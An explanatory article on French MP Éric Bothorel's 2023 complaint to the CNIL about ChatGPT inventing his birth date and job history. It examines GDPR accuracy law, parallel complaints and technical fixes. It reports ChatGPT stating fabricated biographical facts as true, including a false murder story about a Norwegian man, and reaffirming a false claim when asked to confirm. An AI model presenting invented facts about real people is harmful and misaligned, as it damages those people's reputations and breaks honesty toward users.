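# Éric Bothorel's 2023 complaint to the CNIL over ChatGPT's false statements about him

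## Bothorel's complaint and the facts behind it

In April 2023 Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained to France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), that ChatGPT had produced false information about him. The American company OpenAI had released the chatbot to the public a little over four months earlier. According to the French news agency AFP, Bothorel said that ChatGPT had invented details of his life, including his date of birth and job history. On 13 April the CNIL announced that it had opened a procedure on five complaints about ChatGPT, including Bothorel's.

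The complaint falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since 2018. The GDPR requires organisations that use personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, to keep the data accurate. Article 77 lets people complain to a national authority if they believe an organisation has broken the GDPR's rules in handling data about them. A complaint is free and does not require a lawyer. Unlike in a lawsuit, the authority investigates, and it can then fine the organisation or order it to change its practice.

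In France that authority is the CNIL, an independent body dating from 1978. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis (2023), told deputies in *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l’Assemblée nationale* that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months and that one in five French people had told the pollster Odoxa they had used it.

Bothorel was 56 when he complained. He entered the National Assembly in 2017 for a constituency in Côtes-d'Armor, on the north coast of Brittany, and belongs to Renaissance, President Emmanuel Macron's party. Data policy was already his field. The prime minister's office had given him six months to examine public policy on data, algorithms and source code (Hôtel de Matignon, 2020). He delivered the report, *Pour une politique publique de la donnée* (Bothorel, Combes and Vedel, 2020), in December 2020 with Stéphanie Combes, who ran the state's Health Data Hub,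 and Renaud Vedel, who coordinated the state's work on AI. Denis cited the report in 2023 for its point that the CNIL needed more staff, so Bothorel was complaining to an authority that he had argued needed more staff. In March 2025, a parliamentary committee adopted *Amendement n° CS519* (Bothorel and Travert, 2025), which proposed that the CNIL send its annual report to Parliament as well as to the president and the prime minister.

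### What is on record about the complaint

The text of the complaint does not appear to be public, and the press coverage is short. Asokan (2023), in the Information Security Media Group article *European Scrutiny of ChatGPT Grows as Probes Increase*, described a formal complaint over inaccurate information about Bothorel's birth date and work history, which matches AFP's account. Blocman (2023), in the European Audiovisual Observatory note *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*, added that Bothorel alleged possible breaches of the GDPR. None of the three gives the false date, the invented jobs, Bothorel's prompt or the GDPR articles he cited, and none mentions whether he had first asked OpenAI for a correction.

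They also leave out the filing date, but other statements narrow it to about a week. *IA génératives*, a CNIL presentation from June 2023 (Vallet, 2023), dates the French complaints to after Italy acted against ChatGPT. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly over concerns about inaccurate information. On 5 April, the CNIL confirmed to AFP that it had received two complaints, both from other people, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. By 13 April there were five, including Bothorel's. He therefore most likely filed between 5 and 13 April, unless his letter was already in the post when the CNIL gave AFP its count.

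The gaps in the press reports matter less for the birth date than for the career. Bothorel was born on 20 October 1966, and anyone could have quickly checked ChatGPT's answer because the National Assembly publishes its members' dates of birth. A false job history could be anything from a wrong year for a real post to an employer he never had. An invented employer would be much more serious for a politician, but it is unclear from the press reports which kind of error ChatGPT made.

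### How ChatGPT comes to invent a birth date

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that OpenAI trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Vallet put the training text at about 570 gigabytes, drawn from sites including Reddit, the European Parliament, NASA and the newspapers *Le Figaro* and *Ouest-France*. *Ouest-France* is the big regional daily in Bothorel's part of the country, so the training text probably included some about him. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, until the program is good at continuing a text. It does not store the pages for the program to look up later. According to Denis, GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 175 billion parameters.

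Suppose, then, that somebody asks such a program when Éric Bothorel was born.

1. The software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.
2. The form of the answer is easy to predict. After a phrase such as "he was born on", nearly every text continues with a day, a month and a year, and for a sitting deputy the year will usually fall within a few decades.
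3. The content is much harder. If the training text seldom had the right date next to this particular name, no single date stands out from the rest. Thirty years contain about 11,000 dates, and one of them is correct.
4. The software selects a likely token all the same, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, until the sentence is complete.

This procedure never compares the finished sentence with a record. A wrong date reads as fluently as a right one because the fluency comes from the second step and the error from the third.

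The same mechanism can produce more errors in an account of a career, because each token the software selects becomes part of the text it must continue. If the first post in the list is an invented seat on a town council, the most likely continuation is whatever tends to follow such a seat in other politicians' biographies. The later items then fit the first mistake, and the list reads like a plausible career for some other politician.

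David Libeau, a French developer who also complained to the CNIL, writes on his blog that ChatGPT sometimes called him "David Libeskind" but gave his real surname when he clicked the button for a new response. One of his readers commented that the model splits the name into four pieces, "David", "Lib", "e" and "au". If that is right, the two surnames start the same way, and the model had very little text about Libeau to help it predict the rest. Libeau himself linked the error to the fact that he is not famous and the press had written little about him. The episode shows that the same question can produce a true answer on one attempt and a false one on the next.

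Such output is usually called a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Denis used the word in the same sense when she described the failings of generative AI to the deputies. Foo (2024), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, noted that OpenAI had acknowledged "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and regarded the problem as hard to fix. That article covered a later complaint, also over a chatbot's false statements about a real person. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* took OpenAI's side on a complaint of this kind, and compared the program to a person who makes up a date when asked for somebody else's birthday. The comparison describes the mechanism fairly, except that a person who guesses usually sounds unsure.

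In April 2023, hardly any ChatGPT users could have it search the web, which would have given it something better than a guess. OpenAI had announced a browsing add-on on 23 March but was offering it only to a small group of testers. The ordinary version worked from the trained model and the conversation alone, so it could not open the National Assembly's page on Bothorel.

### The other complaints

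The first French complaint came from Zoé Vilain of the campaign group Janus International and did not concern hallucinations. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, she objected that she was not asked to agree to terms of use or a privacy policy when she tried to sign up for an account.

Libeau's complaint is much closer to Bothorel's. According to his blog post, he asked ChatGPT who had created the Hacked font, a typeface modelled on the logo of the video game *Watch Dogs*, and it correctly named David Libeau, a graphic designer based in France. He then asked what else this man had done, and ChatGPT gave what Libeau called "a totally fake biography". The order of the questions makes this good evidence. ChatGPT had already correctly identified him when it attributed the false career to him, so OpenAI could hardly reply that the biography belonged to some other David Libeau.

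Vilain complained as a user, and the GDPR gives users a right to know what a company does with the data they provide. OpenAI could largely meet her objection by redesigning a sign-up page. Bothorel and Libeau complained as people whom ChatGPT describes, many of whom have never opened an account. Better terms of use would not help them. Their complaints were also harder to document, because an investigator who repeats Bothorel's question may get a different birth date, or even the right one, whereas a sign-up page looks the same to every visitor.

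Between the two men the main difference is how much each is known to have argued. Libeau's post goes well beyond the false biography and lists four features that he thinks an AI system needs in order to respect the GDPR:

- a list of sources with every response, for the sake of lawfulness and accuracy (Article 5);
- a tool to find every occurrence of a name in the training data and in what the model infers, so that people can obtain the data about them (Article 15);
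- a means of editing or retraining the model without a given person's data, for the rights to correction and deletion (Articles 16 and 17);
- safeguards that stop the program from generating a person's name or details, for the right to object (Article 21).

He doubted that OpenAI could provide them, and titled the post "ChatGPT will probably never comply with GDPR". Bothorel may have made some of the same points, but the only ground that reports of his complaint attribute to him is that the statements were false. The April coverage does not name the complainants in the remaining two of the five complaints or give their grounds.

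### What Bothorel asked for

Italy's order had turned the public debate in France to whether ChatGPT should be banned. In an interview with the news channel BFMTV, Bothorel said the issue was instead how to make OpenAI comply with the GDPR, according to Asokan. Asokan's report paraphrases a French interview in English, so it is good evidence of Bothorel's general position but not of his wording. It is also unclear from the report what he wanted OpenAI to do. For a false birth date, compliance could mean that OpenAI corrects the date, that ChatGPT declines to give one, or that the company changes how the system treats everybody's data. Some of these would be much harder than others, and Bothorel is not on record as choosing among them.

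The other two complainants held much the same view on a ban. Vilain told AFP that her group was "not anti-tech" and wanted ethical technology. Libeau thought a ban was a poor solution, but he would accept a halt to the processing as a last resort if ChatGPT kept breaking European rules. A commenter on his post replied that legislators had not written the GDPR with this technology in mind and should urgently fix the law. Libeau answered that the technology should change instead.

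The government held a similar position to Bothorel's. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, told the newspaper *La Tribune* in early April that he thought ChatGPT did not respect EU privacy law. When asked, he said France should not follow Italy in banning it, according to Techzine's *French Digital Minister*. He argued that France should first master the technology, then set a framework that holds innovation to the country's principles. He had taken the same position in the National Assembly a few days earlier, when the Socialist deputy Hervé Saulignac questioned the government about national AI strategy (*Intelligence artificielle*). After Barrot answered, Saulignac disclosed that ChatGPT had written the question.

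Barrot agreed with Bothorel only up to a point. According to Asokan, the minister saw Europe's concerns as mainly about the training of the algorithms, and whether OpenAI had processed people's data unlawfully to build the system. Bothorel objected to ChatGPT's output, which is a separate problem because a model built entirely from lawfully obtained text can still produce a wrong date of birth. The minister's view that ChatGPT broke the law also had no legal force. Techzine pointed out that any decision to ban the service in France lay with the CNIL, not Barrot's office. OpenAI disagreed with Barrot, telling AFP after the Italian order that it believed its tool complied with the law.

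## Whether a chatbot's false statement about a person breaches the GDPR

In June 2023, two months after Bothorel complained, the CNIL official Vallet raised the legal question behind the complaint in a talk. He asked on a slide whether it is a breach of the GDPR if ChatGPT produces something inaccurate about a person. The slide did not include an answer. Vallet had sorted the issues into the training data, the language model and the user interface, and he listed this one under the interface, with the other questions about what the system produces. The interface is a good place for a complainant to start, because it is much easier to show that the GDPR covers an answer on a screen than to show that it covers the model behind it.

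A wrong birth date breaches the GDPR only if the date is personal data, OpenAI is responsible for it, and OpenAI has failed to comply with the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d).

### The date and who answers for it

Article 4(1) counts "any information" about an identifiable person as personal data and does not require the information to be true. If it did, the accuracy principle would be pointless, because no personal data could be inaccurate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate, takes the same view. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it read "any information" broadly and wrote that people may obtain "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from an AI model.

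It can be unclear whom a chatbot's statement is about. Many women are called Mia Müller, so the sentence "Mia Müller has lied" may not identify any of them. But when ChatGPT gives a birth date for Éric Bothorel, member of the National Assembly, the statement is clearly about him.

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data, which Article 4(2) defines as any operation on the data, including storage, use and disclosure. It covers automated processing whether or not the data are in a filing system, and requires a filing system only for data that people handle by hand. This answers the objection, made by one reader of the Techdirt article, that a language model is not a "structured filing system". Techdirt's comparison with a person who makes up somebody's birthday also fails as a legal argument, because a guess in a private conversation is not automated processing and the GDPR exempts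 purely personal activities.

Responsibility lies with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. OpenAI chose the training text, built the model and runs the service, while the user supplies only the question. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the May 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT task force treated OpenAI as the controller and put the burden of proving compliance on the company.

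Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains a model and another builds a chatbot on it. The law firm VISCHER (2024) argued that training and use are separate activities with different controllers, and that neither controller is automatically responsible for the other's violations. This argument does not help OpenAI with a complaint about ChatGPT, because OpenAI both trained the model and built the chatbot. A user who copies the false date into a newspaper article may also become a controller, but only for the copy.

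### What the accuracy principle requires

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". It also requires the controller to take "every reasonable step" to ensure that inaccurate data are erased or corrected without delay, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Most of the legal uncertainty about chatbots comes from the qualifiers about reasonableness and purpose.

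On a strict reading, the rule's opening words require accurate data, and OpenAI breaches it as soon as ChatGPT displays a wrong date. On a more lenient reading, the clause about reasonable steps sets the standard, and a wrong date is a breach only if OpenAI failed to do something it reasonably could have done. The strict reading is impractical because almost every large database contains some mistakes. The lenient one leaves open how much a company can excuse by pointing to the limits of its technology. The task force left little room for that excuse. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes it as writing, "Technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". OpenAI also had at least one simple option in 2023, which was to have ChatGPT decline to give a birth date.

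The purpose of the processing matters because the same false statement can be accurate for one use and inaccurate for another. For example, a wrong answer in an exam script is an accurate record of what the candidate wrote. OpenAI described its purpose broadly to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated ChatGPT with three provincial regulators. It said it uses personal information to develop and deploy models that produce contextually relevant text by predicting the next likely word. Fluent text with a false date serves that purpose as well as the same text with the true date.

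The task force accepted part of this argument. It wrote that the purpose of the processing is to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide accurate information, as William Fry reported. But it added that users are likely to take the answers as accurate, according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024), and it still held OpenAI to the accuracy principle. That seems right, because somebody who asks when a deputy was born wants the date, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT for such questions. If a company's description of its purpose determined whether the principle applied, any company could avoid it by describing its purpose vaguely enough.

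### The objection that the model stores nothing

The main objection to applying the rule at all is that a language model learns patterns in text and keeps no record of anyone, so it holds nothing that could be inaccurate. A commenter under David Libeau's blog post wrote: "Learning is not copying. Generating is not retrieving." On this view, the training text is spread across all the model's parameters, so nobody could find the part that concerns Libeau. Libeau replied that cutting a name into tokens does not stop it being personal data, any more than cutting a word into letters does, and that probabilities are also personal data if they are associated with an identifiable person.

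Techdirt raised the same objection to a 2024 complaint by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, over another wrong birthday: "There is no data to correct." But Techdirt conceded that a model can sometimes recreate something close to its training text, and that the complaint would make more sense against a system that retrieves data before it answers. The second concession matters more now than in 2024, because ChatGPT often searches the web before answering. If it repeats a wrong date from a web page, that date is clearly a piece of inaccurate data.

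*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, gives the most careful legal version of the objection. In the commissioner's example, a typical program splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training teaches the model that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about any particular Mia Müller. The commissioner contrasted such fragments with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a specific person or something belonging to one. Researchers have extracted personal details from some models, but the commissioner thought that such attacks took disproportionate effort and might be illegal. The commissioner concluded that a language model contains no personal data and that the accuracy principle does not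 apply to the model itself. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection still treats false answers as subject to the law. In an example from the paper that is close to Bothorel's case, a person enters their name into an organisation's chatbot and gets incorrect information about themselves. According to the commissioner, that person can demand correction and, where the conditions apply, erasure, at least of the chatbot's input and output. The answer names a person and states something about them. Techdirt may well be right that the model contains no faulty record, but Article 4's definition of personal data does not depend on where a statement came from.

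The dispute over whether the model stores personal data still affects how much a complainant can ask for. If the chatbot's answer is the only personal data, OpenAI might satisfy the law by changing or blocking it. If the model contains personal data too, a complaint can also cover the model and perhaps how OpenAI trained it.

National authorities had no common position on this, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB for an opinion in September 2024. The board adopted it that December and rejected the general claim that trained models are anonymous. Information from the training text, it wrote, may remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, given the means that people could reasonably be expected to use:

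- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training text directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether they meant to or not.

Authorities have to judge this case by case, on evidence from the company.

The query test is hard for a general chatbot to pass. If an ordinary question produces a politician's real birth date from the model, the date can be extracted without the elaborate attacks that Hamburg had in mind. An invented date is weaker evidence that the model contains personal data, since it cannot be a copy of the real one. VISCHER took the middle position that a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they occurred often in the training text. On that view, the model might contain a very famous politician's true birthday, but a false birthday for a less famous one would exist only in the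 answer. The EDPB's opinion does not settle how the accuracy principle applies to either, because the board was interpreting the definition of personal data and the rules on lawful processing.

Not all German regulators share Hamburg's view. In July 2025 the federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), launched a consultation on AI models and said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

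The EU has also considered changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information should not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person. The proposal was part of a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that they had agreed to keep the existing definition. They would add wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data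 Privacy Ranking*. The existing definition applies until they agree on a change and it takes effect. The Commission's version would probably make little difference to an answer that gives a deputy's full name, but it could help a company argue that its model's parameters are not personal data.

### Whether a warning is enough

OpenAI could also argue in its defence that it tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers. The commenter who argued with Libeau made this point, and ChatGPT has displayed the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." On this argument, if users know that a date may be wrong, OpenAI has not presented it as a fact.

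Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case in Norway shows how little such a warning can do. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). All of that was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* noted that it was unclear how ChatGPT got the true details. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority under Article 5(1)(d). It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust the model, and to penalise the company.

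The true details make the warning less useful. A careful reader who follows the advice and checks the home town and the children will find both correct, and so have more reason to believe the rest. As in Libeau's case, the true details also show that the answer was about the right man. The warning is also addressed to the user, but the damage falls on the person described, who may never learn of the conversation. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, said that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may all be untrue, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved with online search. The statement quoted by the BBC did not rely on the disclaimer.

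The wording of Article 5(1)(d) also suggests that a warning is not enough, because it requires reasonable steps to erase or correct inaccurate data, and a warning does neither. The EDPB's task force had reached this conclusion before the Norwegian complaint. It wanted OpenAI to tell users that the text may be "biased or made up", according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, but found such measures "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The task force called its views preliminary, and national investigations were still under way, so its report carries less weight than a decision against OpenAI would.

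A warning is more persuasive when it fits what the user is doing. If somebody asks for a comic story about a deputy, a made-up birthday in it misleads nobody. The warning is much less persuasive when somebody asks a plain question about a person's life.

### The Canadian finding on the same models

In a joint report dated 6 May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners decided a similar question under Canadian laws. The report covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that OpenAI was using in ChatGPT when Bothorel complained. Under Canada's federal privacy law, personal information must be as accurate, complete and up to date as its purposes require. The regulators accepted that this does not mean perfect accuracy. They expected more accuracy in an answer used to assess a job or housing application than in a wedding speech, and they gave a request for a person's biography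 as an example of a permitted use that could damage a reputation.

OpenAI had little evidence of how often ChatGPT was wrong about people. In its own tests, between 20 and 50 per cent of answers were wrong, depending on the model and the subject, according to the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec's *Enquête conjointe sur OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI objected that it had not designed these tests to measure accuracy about individuals. When the regulators asked for figures that did, it referred them to an outside study with an error rate of 3 per cent, but that study measured mistakes in tasks such as summarising a document. OpenAI then confirmed that it had never measured the general accuracy of the two models' answers about individuals. This would be a problem in Europe too, because Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and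 OpenAI would find it hard to show that it took every reasonable step against an error it had not measured.

The regulators also found that the warning was in small grey type at the bottom of the page, away from the answer, and that GPT-3.5 gave no sources that a user could check. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had worked on a certain research project, and it repeated the claim when the testers asked it to confirm.

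Canada's federal and Alberta commissioners found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules. British Columbia's commissioner found a breach only where someone used ChatGPT's answer to make a decision about the person or where the answer went to another organisation. Quebec's found no breach, because its accuracy rules apply only when a company uses the information to make a decision about someone, and there was not enough evidence of this in ChatGPT's case. The GDPR's accuracy principle has no such limit, so the federal and Alberta findings are the better comparison for Bothorel's complaint. They are still an imperfect guide, because the Canadian commissioners criticised OpenAI largely for poor warnings and missing sources. Better warnings could therefore do more to satisfy Canadian law than the EDPB's task force would accept under the GDPR.

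The federal commissioner treated the accuracy problem as "conditionally resolved", partly because ChatGPT can now search the web and link to its sources. Without web access, a group of OpenAI's earlier models had correctly answered an average of 41 per cent of questions about people. OpenAI also supplied newer results from tests on short biographies, reporting that GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model, had hallucination rates of 1.0 per cent with web access and 3.7 per cent without. These results are more reassuring for a member of parliament than for someone as little known as Libeau, because the biographies were of notable people.

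## What it takes to correct a false answer

Anyone whom ChatGPT describes wrongly can go to OpenAI before going to a regulator, and does not need an account to do so. The GDPR gives people four rights that would help someone in Bothorel's position:

- Under Article 15 (access), he could ask for a copy of the data that OpenAI processes about him, and for any information it has about where the data came from.
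- Under Article 16 (rectification), he could ask OpenAI to replace the false birth date with the true one.
- Under Article 17 (erasure), he could ask OpenAI to delete the false date, for example because the company had no lawful reason to process it. The article makes an exception for processing that freedom of expression and information requires, which matters for politicians.
- Under Article 21 (objection), he could ask OpenAI to stop using data about him, for reasons specific to his situation. The right applies when a company relies on its "legitimate interests", as OpenAI does for personal information in its training data, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

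OpenAI has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

These rights work well for a customer database, where a clerk can find the wrong entry and correct it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the right to rectification assumes someone can trace an error to a specific item of data, and that this is rarely possible with a language model's output.

Libeau's four features were meant to make the law work for ChatGPT. The commenter under his post said two of them, the means of editing the model and the safeguards against generating a person's details, were technically impossible. The commenter was too pessimistic about the safeguards, because OpenAI later told another complainant that it could block answers about him.

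### Another wrong birth date

The closest known parallel to Bothorel's complaint is one that noyb filed with Austria's data protection authority on 29 April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. noyb did not name him, but its founder, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

Schrems had first asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused because it could not correct the data. It could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by filtering out all information about him. Schrems had also asked for access to his data, but OpenAI did not disclose what it processed about him, where the data came from or who received it. According to noyb's case log, *C078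 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent him a further reply in June 2024, after the complaint, but it still seemed incomplete to noyb.

noyb asked the authority to investigate, to order OpenAI to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and to fine the company. The case later moved to Ireland. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that if a system cannot produce accurate and transparent results, nobody may use it to generate data about individuals. That goes much further than Schrems's own request. Taken literally, it would stop ChatGPT from answering questions about any living person, including the many it answers correctly.

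Seven months earlier, on 11 September 2023, Denis had told French deputies that an investigation of a system like ChatGPT has to cover the chat application, the training data and the underlying model. OpenAI could try to correct a false birth date in any of the three, with very different results.

### Correcting the training data

If a web page in the training data gives the wrong date, OpenAI can correct or delete the passage. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the current version of recommendations it issued in 2025, the CNIL regards requests to do so as fairly similar to requests about any other large dataset. Finding the passage is the hard part, and the CNIL suggests that a developer could ask the person for the addresses of the relevant web pages and look them up in an index of the pages it collected.

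However, the developer may not have such an index. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), a CNIL consultation draft, would have required developers to keep the address of every page they collect. The final version drops this requirement and calls only for sufficient documentation of the sources. The change saves developers work but makes it harder for someone like Bothorel to trace a false statement to its source through an access request.

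Corrections published elsewhere do not automatically reach the training data either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined errors in EU laws, internet standards and scientific papers for which an official body had published a correction or retraction. A dataset that contains the text as first published lacks the correction unless whoever collected the text added it. A deputy who persuades a local newspaper to correct an old article would face the same problem, and the correction would get much less publicity.

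OpenAI cleans its training data mainly to protect privacy. It excludes sites that mostly collect personal information, removes duplicates and masks many personal details. These steps make a model less likely to repeat a private person's address. They may do little to improve accuracy, since a model trained on fewer mentions of a birth date has less information to draw on when somebody asks for it.

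If ChatGPT invented a date, the training data may contain no false passage to correct. Deleting the pages about Bothorel could lead to more false answers, because the next model would have fewer true facts about him and might guess more. OpenAI could instead add pages with the right date, which should help the next model, but the existing model would not change until OpenAI trained it again.

### Changing the trained model

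Denis told the deputies that it was technically impossible to correct data inside a trained model, because this would require retraining it completely. She suggested modules that would correct the model's errors instead, but did not describe how they would work. She still thought the law applied to the model, and said that the rights of access and objection had to take some practical form there.

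Full retraining repeats the most expensive part of building a model, which is out of proportion to correcting one birth date. The CNIL therefore suggests that developers retrain periodically and deal with many requests at once. Retraining works better for false statements that the model memorised than for those it made up, because a new model that has learned nothing about Bothorel's birthday can still produce a date when asked.

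One way researchers have tried to correct models with less computation is model editing, which changes a small part of the parameters so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine leading methods on two open models. In one of their examples, an edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then answered "English" both when asked what her native language was and when asked what it was not. All nine methods failed on negated questions of this kind, and all did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. The edits seem to have linked the name to a word without teaching the model the fact.

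An edit of this kind might correct ChatGPT's answer to "When was Bothorel born?" but not its answers to related questions, such as how old he was when he entered parliament. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) calls progress on applying edited facts to new questions "far from satisfactory" after years of work. OpenAI may have better methods for its own models, but the published research gives a regulator little reason to assume that editing would work.

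Removing a fact is not reliable either. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five removal methods on invented personal details, including years of birth, and found that the methods often hid the information without erasing it.

OpenAI also has to know what the model has learned about a person before it can remove anything or answer an access request. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, developed a test of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true fact about someone than to false alternatives, across several wordings of the question. In tests on 200 people and 15 models, larger models had memorised more, and models had memorised more about people with a bigger presence on the web. A model is therefore more likely to contain true facts about a deputy than about a private person.

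The CNIL accepts that developers cannot yet find everything a model has memorised about a person. It recommends that developers accept prompts from the person that seem to reveal personal data, run their own set of questions, and send the person examples of the results. With partners including France's cybersecurity agency, the CNIL is also developing a software library to test whether a model processes personal data. These measures would give Bothorel a partial reply to an access request, though far less than the complete search tool that Libeau wanted.

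### Blocking the answer

An output filter blocks or changes certain answers without altering the model. It is much cheaper than retraining, and a company can add one quickly. OpenAI offered Schrems such a filter, but it would remove everything about him.

A program can find a name with a simple text search. To remove only a false birth date, it has to recognise every sentence that states or implies the date, such as "he turned 50 last week", and let everything else through. A filter that checks only for a name in the question could also miss questions that identify a deputy by constituency instead.

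Blocking a politician's name deprives the public of true information. A voter in Côtes-d'Armor could no longer ask ChatGPT about Bothorel's votes, his report on data policy or his proposal on the CNIL's annual report. The block would remove answers about other people called Éric Bothorel too. A politician could also use a small error as a pretext to remove accurate but unflattering answers. Bothorel is not on record as wanting any of this, and a block would be a strange result for a complaint about false information.

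The CNIL's recommendations take the public's interest into account. In one example, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model that correctly informs users about public figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. The CNIL gives more weight to a request when false statements could harm the person, for example by accusing them of a crime or presenting them as dead. Under this approach, Bothorel probably could not insist on retraining over a wrong birth date. He would have a stronger case over a job history with an invented employer, depending on who the employer was.

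The CNIL's 2024 draft relied on retraining unless its cost was disproportionate, and did not offer output filters as an alternative. The final version allows filters when retraining is disproportionate, provided the company shows that they are effective and that users cannot get around them. These filters are close to the corrective modules that Denis suggested in 2023. The CNIL adds that if the techniques improve, companies may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

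It also favors general rules that detect and mask personal data over a list of people who have complained, partly because such a list could help outsiders work out who is on it. General rules suit a program that has no reason to discuss real people, but they suit ChatGPT poorly because people use it to ask about politicians, and masking every birth date would remove many correct ones.

noyb does not think that a filter is enough. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the group argued that the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems as much as to data the company shares, so OpenAI cannot hide a false statement and keep processing it. The argument is strong if the model has memorised the statement. It is weaker if the model makes up a new date each time, because there may be no false data left once the filter has stopped the answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)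 calls the choice between filter and model "the open doctrinal question of this decade".

### What OpenAI offers now

People can now use an online form to ask OpenAI to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, they must prove their identity, link to the relevant conversations and explain why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering factors such as their role in public life, the harm to them and whether the information is true.

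A false birth date should be easy to correct, because Bothorel could send OpenAI a link to his page on the National Assembly's website. An invented job could be harder, because OpenAI gives weight to authoritative sources but does not investigate disputed facts itself. Bothorel would have to prove that he never held the job, and employers do not publish that information.

The form offers removal, not correction. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, lets people request "a correction or removal", but OpenAI considers such requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Under that policy, Bothorel could ask for the true date, but OpenAI does not promise that he would get it.

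### Answers from the web

ChatGPT can now search the web before it answers, which is probably the most useful change since 2023. When it finds the National Assembly's page, it can copy the date instead of guessing. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT stopped calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer after OpenAI added search for questions about people, but thought the false story might remain in the model. The figures OpenAI gave Canada's regulators also suggest that search helps, but they come from the company's own tests on notable people, so it is unclear how much search helps someone with few reliable pages about them.

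Search also makes some errors easier to correct. If ChatGPT repeats a wrong date from a website, the publisher can fix the page, and later searches can find the new version without any change to the model. But the person first has to find out where the error came from. The CNIL warns that people may blame a model for information that the system around it fetched from elsewhere, and then send their request to the wrong organisation.

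ChatGPT does not search the web for every question, and it can still guess when it relies on the model alone. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59 per cent of the time when it lacked the answer, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol 55 per cent. In September, the firm had reported a fall from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but it has since revised the test, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

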